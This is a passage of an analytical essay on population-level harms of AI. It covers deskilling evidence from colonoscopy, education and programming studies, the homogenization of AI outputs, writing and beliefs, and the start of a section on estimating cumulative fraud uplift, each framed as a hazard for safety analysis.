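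*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

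Three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for almost 28 years on average. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on the software was partly to blame. The doctors may still have known what an adenoma looks like but searched less carefully on days without the software.

The mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops, which could happen by chance if those initial rates were unusually high.

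A Norwegian trial examined what happens after doctors stop using such software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
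|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided rate was significantly different afterwards from what it had been before.

This result doesn't rule out skill loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, which would lower their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Two of them also did fewer than 20 examinations in that phase.

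Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any deskilling may be temporary. Temporary deskilling would matter less to a hospital that decides to stop using AI than to one facing a sudden outage, which needs its doctors to perform well on the first day.

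The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes the longest study, in which Okumura and colleagues analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years at a single centre. Unaided detection did not get worse after the centre introduced the software, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the team included developers of the software, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

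*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That result is a reason for concern, but it comes from a single country. Two other studies did not find the same effect, though they could have missed a modest one.

### Never-skilling: the evidence from students and programmers

The evidence that AI can prevent people from learning is stronger, because several researchers have run randomized experiments. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to AI while they practised mathematics. According to PsyPost, the experiment took place at a large school in Turkey and included four 90-minute sessions.

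Some students used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions meant to protect learning. Grades on practice problems were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm.

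Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their own learning, so they would have been poor judges of the problem.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study carried out through an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested 52 programmers. More than half had at least seven years' experience, but none had used Trio, a Python programming library. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

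The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the available marks (the paper gives the difference as 17%). They weren't significantly faster either. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI met more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to resolve them alone.

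They also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
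| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who learned more may already have been better or more curious programmers. But if the pattern holds, a provider couldn't estimate skill loss by counting queries, the way a hospital can add up privacy losses. Two people could have the assistant write the same code, and one might learn far more than the other from the follow-up questions.

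Both experiments tested people soon after they had used AI, so neither could establish what they would know a year later. Other experiments have found that AI can improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), a study with 274 participants, people who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17% on mathematics problems, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, a large effect.

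### Ten years of mathematics problems

The closest thing to a measurement of a whole population comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million attempts to learn a topic between 2015 and 2025. They couldn't see whether a student was using AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds, but a graph problem is harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen.

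After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, college students began to spend less time on word problems relative to graph problems. The difference reached 27% after eleven quarters. It was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. Fifth graders, who have less freedom to use AI unsupervised, showed no detectable change.

To find out whether students were also learning less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at tests that colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. A weaker generation of students or a change in the curriculum is unlikely to explain both results. AI can explain both if students learn less when they practise with it and then use it again in unsupervised tests.

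The 25% fall is in the odds of a correct answer, so the loss is smaller than it may seem. A student who would have had an 80% chance of answering correctly would instead have a 75% chance. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* equates the loss with a fall from 80% to 60%, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%. The estimate is also imprecise, since it is based on 6,698 answers and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2% to one of 44%.

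Another reason for caution is that the data on study time and the data on test results come from different groups of students, so the researchers can't follow one student from using AI to failing a test. Four of the researchers also work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and according to FutureEd the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The study nevertheless shows that anyone who wants to measure unaided skill has to supervise the test. A college that relied on unsupervised tests would have concluded that its students were improving. Shen and Tamkin had the same trouble in their first two pilot studies, where between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

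The comparison may not work for much longer. Rismanchian and colleagues expect AI agents that can control a browser to make graph problems easier to hand over to AI too. If that happens, researchers will lose their comparison group, as they might in a profession where nearly everyone uses AI.

### From an average to a whole profession

None of these studies shows that a profession has lost a skill, or is about to. The Polish and Norwegian studies covered 32 doctors between them, who were not chosen to represent all endoscopists. A programmer who learns little about one library in an hour may pick it up later at work. The ALEKS data cover many more people, but most of them won't need to solve word problems unaided in their jobs.

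A larger sample wouldn't be enough on its own, because an average doesn't show how many people have fallen below a standard. Suppose 100 endoscopists each have an unaided detection rate of 30%, and the minimum standard is 25%. If everyone's rate drops by 4 points, the average becomes 26% and everyone still meets the standard. If 20 of them drop by 20 points and the rest stay the same, the average is also 26%, but those 20 now detect at a rate of 10%, far below the standard.

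Somebody therefore has to test individual doctors, which is difficult with ordinary patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, at the usual level of significance, a licensing board would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the fall and as many from after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. It would be better for the board to show every doctor the same recorded examinations, in which experts have already located the growths.

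### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airlines faced the same problem much earlier, since the autopilot does most of the flying on a normal flight. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew lost control and all 228 people on board died. The two copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

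In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and three colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Testing only how they handled the controls would have missed this.

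In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert about manual flying. An analysis of flight data had found an increase in handling errors, and the FAA warned that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft from a dangerous state. It encouraged airlines to train pilots in manual flying and to let them fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload was low.

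The FAA addressed the alert to the airlines, which train pilots and decide when they may switch the autopilot off. No manufacturer had to limit the total hours pilots spent on autopilot. The alert only recommended more practice in flying by hand. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, but in 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

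### Writing the hazard

An analyst could widen the earlier hazard about physicians, which covered only outages, to any profession and any failure of the AI:

"Fewer practitioners can perform the task unaided to the agreed standard than are needed if the AI fails."

The AI can fail in two ways, and each requires a different number of skilled people. In an outage, the region from the earlier example needs 20 radiologists who can work alone. The AI can also make an error that nobody notices. Suppose it misses 200 lesions a year, and radiologists who have kept the skill catch half of the misses they see, while those who have lost it catch none. If all 100 radiologists have the skill, 100 lesions go unnoticed. If only 20 have it and everyone reads the same number of scans, those 20 see 40 of the misses and catch 20, so 180 lesions go unnoticed. The region would have enough skilled radiologists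 for an outage, but undetected errors would already be harming patients while the software was running. Its hospitals would need a separate, higher minimum number of skilled radiologists to guard against these errors.

If the system boundary is drawn around the provider, the hazard fails the first of the Handbook's three tests, which requires a hazard to be a state of the system. The radiologists are users, so they belong to the environment, and the company that makes the software doesn't train them or decide how they work. The company also can't see their loss of skill. In the mathematics example, McGraw Hill had the results of supervised tests and the chatbot companies had the students' conversations with chatbots, but neither had both.

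A provider could write a narrower hazard about its own product. For a tutor sold to schools, this might be "in more than a tenth of practice sessions, the AI gives the full answer before the student has tried the problem". This is a state of the deployment, and it leads to a loss if the students get no other practice. Bastani and colleagues' experiment suggests that the provider can prevent this state while the tutor still does its job, since students with GPT Tutor got better grades on practice problems than those with GPT Base. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that any company deploying a model could add such safeguards, because they change only the model's instructions.

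This works less well for a general-purpose assistant. An engineer who needs working code quickly may send the same request as a trainee who is supposed to be learning, but the two need different answers. A student who finds the tutor tiresome can also switch to another company's chatbot.

The hazard for the whole profession easily passes the first two tests when the boundary is drawn around the population. The third test is whether anyone can prevent the hazard without giving up the tool. Doctors in Norway, and at the centre that Okumura and colleagues studied, used the software without a detectable loss of skill, which suggests that using AI need not cause deskilling.

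It is less clear how to keep them separate. Having people work regularly without AI, as the FAA recommended for pilots, may not be enough. In the Polish centres, the detection rate fell even though 648 of the 1,382 examinations after the software arrived were unaided. If the software caused the fall, doing nearly half of the work without it did not prevent it. A hospital that schedules unaided practice should therefore also test whether it works.

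The people responsible also have to act well before the population reaches the limit. Suppose again that 4 skilled radiologists retire each year, and that training a replacement to work unaided takes five years. If the licensing board waits until only 20 are left, all of them will have retired before the first replacements are ready. To keep 20, it has to start training replacements when 40 are left.

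The boundary only has to enclose the practitioners and the organizations that can test and train them, not the whole public. For outages, it might enclose one hospital and its staff. One hospital can't prevent never-skilling, though, because it hires people who trained elsewhere. Preventing it takes a medical school or a licensing board, and each needs to know that the task is its responsibility, which was already a difficulty with Vioxx.

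### Does it matter whether AI is the cause?

A region with too few skilled radiologists is in danger during an AI outage, whether its radiologists lost their skills through using AI or the best of them took jobs abroad. The hazard is the shortage itself, which is a state of the region, so an analyst can define it and a board can measure it before anyone has established the cause. This makes the population boundary easier to use than the weak evidence on deskilling might suggest.

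The choice of remedy depends on the cause. If over-reliance on AI is responsible, hospitals can change how their staff use it, but if radiologists are leaving because of low pay, unaided practice won't bring them back. The cause matters most at the provider boundary, because no one can set a limit for a company until it knows how much skill is lost through its own product. No study has produced that figure. Rismanchian and colleagues could attribute their results to AI only indirectly, and could not divide the responsibility among the companies whose chatbots students use.

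### When a lost skill is no loss

Some people will object that professions have always dropped skills they no longer needed. Few engineers can use a slide rule, and nobody proposes to test whether they can. If AI reads scans better than any radiologist, radiologists may no longer need to be able to read them unaided.

The objection is right about many skills. An engineer whose calculator breaks can borrow another, and the calculation can usually wait. The engineer still decides what to calculate and can tell if the result is absurd. Rismanchian and colleagues call this kind of use "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands over one step but keeps control of the reasoning. They contrast it with "cognitive surrender", in which the person adopts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny.

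Whether an unaided skill still matters depends on what happens when the tool fails. A pilot has to keep flying the plane if the autopilot fails, and a patient with a suspected stroke can't wait a week for someone to read a scan. A routine colonoscopy can usually wait a few days, so outages are a weak reason for endoscopists to preserve their unaided skill. A better reason is that the software can miss a growth, and a doctor who can't recognize one won't notice the error.

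Hospitals might also prepare for an outage by buying a second AI system, and would then need fewer radiologists who can work without AI. The second system helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first, as could happen if both run in the same data centre or depend on the same underlying model.

The tool would also have to be clearly better than the people whose skill it replaces. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations when they used the software, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment, and the patients may have differed, but these results give the centres no reason to treat unaided detection as obsolete.

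## Homogenized writing and beliefs: is the harm present in any single interaction?

A test of one radiologist would reveal a lost ability to read scans unaided, but a loss of variety can be seen only across a group. Suppose a thousand students ask an AI model for help with an essay on the same novel. Each may hand in a better essay than they could have written alone, while their teachers read the same argument a thousand times. Nobody could find this problem by marking one essay, because similarity is a relation between essays.

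Homogenization is therefore the best candidate for a harm that is absent from every interaction but present in the population. An evaluator can still detect it without surveying the whole population, by asking a model the same question 50 times and comparing the answers. A provider can do this before release.

But such a test covers only the model's outputs. People choose among outputs and edit them, so their writing may stay varied even when the outputs are similar. Similar writing, in turn, does not establish that people's beliefs have become more alike, because people who write alike may still disagree about politics.

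### Measuring similarity

Researchers usually compare texts by means of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. For a collection of n texts, the mean pairwise similarity is

2 / (n(n − 1)) × (the sum of the cosine similarities of all pairs).

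Three essays with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have a mean similarity of 0.7. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs. A single essay forms no pairs, so it has no mean similarity score.

Decisions need a different measure. Suppose three companies screen job applicants with AI, and each system fails 10% of people by wrongly rejecting them. If the errors are independent, the share of applicants whom all three reject is

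0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring homogenized outcomes by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If those shares are 4% and 0.1%, the ratio is 40. A ratio of 1 means that the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data had consistently higher ratios. The results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks), and depended on how the developer had adapted it.

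The ratio measures homogenization separately from accuracy, so it can rise while fewer people are harmed. If all three systems improved until each failed the same 1% of applicants, the ratio would jump from 40 to 10,000, but the share of people rejected everywhere would fall from 4% to 1%. The analysis should therefore define the hazard by a limit on that share, not on the ratio. Some shared rejections are also correct. Bommasani and colleagues point out that someone who hasn't passed the bar exam has no legitimate complaint if every law firm rejects them.

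In this example, the harm is partly present in each interaction, since a wrongful rejection hurts the applicant even if another company makes an offer. But no company can see from its own records that the other two rejected the same person.

### How a more accurate tool can make decisions worse

The harm is harder to find when every user of a shared tool makes better decisions with it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that harm can still occur in a simple model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The recruiters make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

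Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. A recruiter puts the best one first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan used, a firm can expect to hire someone of the following value:

| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
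| This firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gets 61.9, less than the 62.1 each would get if both kept their recruiters.

The loss occurs because the firms no longer get a second opinion. If the algorithm underrates the best candidate, it does so for both firms, whereas a second recruiter might not make the same mistake. In this example, the best candidate ends up without a job 12.4% of the time when both firms use the algorithm, and 11.6% of the time when both use recruiters. An auditor who tested the algorithm against either recruiter would correctly find the algorithm more accurate.

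Kleinberg and Raghavan give two conditions that together guarantee such a case:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is worth more on average than the second choice on the same list. This makes an independent ranking more useful to the second firm than a copy of the first firm's ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind.

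If both conditions hold, for any recruiter there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would be better off without it. The theorem doesn't cover every more accurate algorithm. In the example, one that put the best candidate first 69% of the time would give each firm 65.4, so both would gain from sharing it.

The conditions also fail under some assumptions about ranking errors. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of rankings, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. With 15 candidates and one kind of random error, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

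The known losses are mostly small. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in one example with two firms. In another, with three firms, the value per firm fell from 0.552 to 0.551. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that for any number of firms, if each chooses the ranking that suits it, the candidates they hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of rankings. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without the second assumption, the loss has no limit.

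These are theorems about simplified firms, and neither paper measured the effect in a real labour market. But the theorems show that, in principle, a tool can make decisions worse across a group even though each member is right to prefer it.

### Similar outputs

*Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) is probably the largest study of whether AI models give similar answers. They asked more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended questions from real conversations, 50 times each, and describe 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models, both from the Qwen family, wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

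It is hard to tell whether 0.8 is high without something to compare it with. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but the answers in each pair respond to different questions, and Jiang and colleagues call the range only a reference for the scale.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7 simply because they shared a topic and format.

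| Pairs of answers to the same question | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues report | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs with different ideas, as labelled by an AI model | 54% | 20% |
| Pairs from different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |

The first row comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method intended to make answers more varied. Much of the similarity is expected because the answers respond to the same question. But that doesn't explain all of it, since pairs in the first row exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

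Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so this figure is not typical. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and the models may simply have learned the comparison from human writing.

To find out, researchers would have to put the same questions to people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this in a small pilot but discarded the results because they suspected that most of the answers had come from AI. An older comparison suggests a real difference between people and AI. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4. The comparison covered only one genre and one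 model, which is now more than three years old.

### Similar writing

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

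Writers who could get up to five ideas from the AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. Those who scored lowest on a word test of creativity before the task gained the most. But the stories in both AI groups were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five. These increases were about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people working alone.

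Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories. The result resembles the hiring example, except that here the individual gain and the collective loss were observed in an experiment with real people.

Other experiments have had the opposite result. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tire. Before answering, the volunteers saw examples, which in one condition all came from earlier participants and in the others included a few or many from ChatGPT. Each person's idea then became an example for later participants. With many AI examples, the ideas in a group became more varied, and variety also grew faster, but individual ideas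 were no more creative. With only a few AI examples, variety did not increase in this way.

The two experiments had different comparison groups, which may explain why their results disagree. Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who worked alone. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the comparison group saw one another's ideas, which can also make people think alike, and ChatGPT may have introduced ideas that the group would have missed. Whether AI reduces variety may therefore depend on whether people would otherwise work alone or see each other's ideas. The way people used AI also differed. A writer who asks for an opening idea is likely to build the story on it, but someone who sees a list of examples can ignore them.

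Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed all 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. The papers' vocabulary became more varied, whereas it should have narrowed if AI had made researchers write alike. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but shared phrasing had returned to its historical level by 2026. Words that researchers associate with AI, such as "delve", became more common until about 2024 and then declined.

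*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) studied traces of scientists' native languages in their English papers, a kind of variety that disappears when everyone writes the same polished English. The researchers trained classifiers to guess the native languages, and the classifiers' scores fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over the whole period. Most of the decline came before large language models, around the time neural machine translation appeared in 2016, and the later decline was smaller and not statistically significant. But native languages became much harder to identify when the researchers had a language model rewrite the papers. AI can evidently remove this kind of variety, although its effect on published papers has been modest so far.

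Both studies measured style, so they could have missed a convergence of ideas. A scientist might use a wider vocabulary to propose the same experiment as everyone else. The studies also cover academic writing, which editors and conventions had made fairly uniform long before AI.

### Similar beliefs

There is some evidence that AI can change what people believe. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others in which 1,506 people used a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they later reported believing.

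An assistant that changes people's opinions makes them more alike only if it pulls them towards a common point. If it moved everyone ten points in the same direction on a 100-point scale, people would disagree as much as before. But suppose each conversation moves a user 1% of the way towards 50. Someone at 20 would move by 0.3 points the first time, which no survey could detect in one person. After about 70 conversations each, users would be half as far from 50, and from each other, as they were at the start, even if the assistant had said nothing false or manipulative.

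*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes a mechanism that could make people converge on a false belief and keep it. AI models learn from what users say and repeat it to other users, who treat the answer as independent evidence. The models then learn from those users too, so both users and models count the same evidence repeatedly.

In their mathematical model, people try to estimate a number from their own noisy measurements and from the advice of one AI. Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ how much each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own evidence. With N − 1 people and one AI, the group locks in a false belief if

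(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Below this limit, everyone eventually finds the right answer from their own measurements. A group of 100 people exceeds the limit if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

The AI would probably give each user less weight as the number of users grew, so even with millions of users, a small amount of trust might not lead to lock-in. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition for lock-in would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would lock in a false belief only if they trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

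They tested the idea in two ways. First, they had 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model, repeatedly consult an AI authority that could see all their opinions. The group converged on an extreme view on each of four controversial topics. Real people may not behave like this. According to *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), people change their beliefs less than the language models that play them, and the two sets of changes are only weakly related. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), a comparison with 391 people, found that the models overestimated how many people hold neutral views. The result also depends on the set-up. In the simulated debates of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an AI model instructed to be neutral drew like-minded groups away from extreme views.

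The second test used real conversations. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of messages from about 167,000 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in the messages were. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each time a new version of a model arrived. For the most active 1% of users, all six analyses pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

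Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence, since something else may have changed at the same time as the models. Messages also show what people ask a chatbot about, not what they believe. A user who starts asking only about tax policy may hold the same opinions on religion as before. The case for homogenized beliefs is therefore weaker than the case for similar outputs, because it rests on a plausible mechanism and some suggestive data.

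### Writing the hazard

For outputs, an analyst could write a hazard within the provider boundary:

"More than half of the assistant's answers to an open-ended question in a month express the same main idea."

This passes the Handbook's three tests. It is a state of the deployment, and the provider can measure it by sampling answers. In a worst-case environment, where users copy the answers and have no other source of ideas, it leads to a loss of variety. It also seems preventable. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. They didn't check whether the answers were still good, and the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, so a provider would have to test both. The hazard has to exclude factual questions, since everyone who asks for the boiling point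 of water should get the same answer.

A limit of this kind has an advantage over the limits on privacy loss and fraud, because nobody has to divide a total among the companies. Two hospitals can each keep to their own privacy budget and together exceed the patient's. But if every AI provider keeps the most common idea to half of its answers, no idea can make up more than half of all the answers people receive, because the overall share is an average of the providers' shares. The limit may be stricter than necessary. If one company's assistant always compared time to a river, a second company's to a thief and a third's to a sculptor, all three would break the limit, although the public would be getting three equally common metaphors.

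The provider can guarantee only that the assistant's answers are varied. If the assistant offers five metaphors and everyone picks the first, people's writing will still be uniform. An analysis of what people write and believe therefore has to include the users.

At that wider boundary, "opinions are too similar" would be too vague to serve as a hazard. A more precise hazard concerns how people reach their opinions:

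"So many of the people deciding a question rely on AI models with the same errors that one error could determine the outcome."

The 100 people who ask for advice are in this hazardous state once 51 of them use the same model, because a shared error then misleads the majority. The state is defined by dependence on the same model rather than by agreement, so it doesn't include people who reach the same conclusion from separate evidence.

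This hazard fails the first test within the provider boundary, because a company whose model advises 30 of the 100 people can't tell whether another model that makes the same mistakes advises 30 more. The hazard passes the first two tests within the population boundary, because the reliance is a state of the group and leads to a wrong decision if the models are wrong.

The third test depends on the group. A hiring committee can have its members write down their own judgements before they consult an AI, so that the chair can see whether those judgements differed. Nobody could make a whole electorate do this. A competition authority could stop one company from advising most of the public without having to judge anyone's opinions. But this would help only if rival models made different mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues found similarity between models, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

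### Choosing a baseline

This second hazard covers decisions that can turn out to be wrong, but not a loss of variety in fiction, style or values, where there may be no shared error. In those areas, somebody has to decide how much variety there should be, and each obvious baseline has a problem.

The natural comparison is with people working without AI, but Schaeffer and colleagues discovered that such people are now hard to find. Whether AI reduces variety also depends on the comparison group. It does compared with people who work alone, if Doshi and Hauser are right, but it may increase variety compared with people who copy one another.

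Past writing is easier to measure because old texts still exist, but writing was already changing before AI assistants. Someone who compared scientists' English today with their English in 2015 might blame AI assistants for a change that began with translation software. It is also unclear whether the change is a loss, since scientists writing in a second language may be glad that reviewers can no longer tell that English isn't their first.

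*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) suggests a third baseline, the amount of conformity that would be best for everyone. In its mathematical model, writers gain something from following a shared norm but may also value being distinctive. Each writer considers only their own interests, so the population may conform more than is good for it. The paper calls the resulting loss of diversity the "price of monoculture". In theory, this baseline separates useful standardization from excessive conformity. Calculating the price for real people would require knowing how much they value variety. The model also covers only linguistic style, not opinions.

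Beliefs pose a further difficulty because better information can also make people agree more. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and 60% of people choose the right one while 10% choose each of the others. Two people picked at random agree 40% of the time. If an accurate assistant raises the share with the right answer to 90%, and the rest divide evenly among the other four, agreement rises to about 81%. A regulator who enforced a minimum level of disagreement would have to make some of these people wrong again. But agreement would also be about 81% if 90% had settled on the same wrong answer, so the level of agreement doesn't show whether people are right.

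A public that agrees for good reasons should change its mind when the evidence changes, whereas in lock-in a false belief persists. Qiu and colleagues therefore want future simulations to include new evidence. Researchers could also study real people, measuring whether those who rely heavily on one assistant take longer to give up a common belief after experts discover it is false.

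## Cumulative uplift: can anyone see and limit the total?

Almost everyone counts fraud and biological attacks as losses, whereas people may never agree on how varied a public's opinions should be. The total is also easier to define than for the other two harms because uplift is mostly additive, so small increases in many people's chances of success add up to extra crimes. The difficulty is finding someone who can observe and limit that total.

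A simple model is enough to start with:

extra successes = number of actors × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI).

Suppose that 200,000 people in a country each attempt one fraud a year, and that AI raises their success rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. (These numbers are hypothetical, like all the others about fraud below.) The number of extra frauds each year is

200,000 × (0.011 − 0.010) = 200.

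The model uses a fixed number of actors, but AI may also lead more people to attempt fraud. If another 10,000 tried and 1.1% succeeded, there would be 110 more frauds. A test of how much AI helps one person would miss all of these.

### Too small for a trial to detect

The best way to measure uplift is a randomized trial, in which one group attempts a task with AI and another attempts it without. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need

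n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.011 × 0.989) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000 people.

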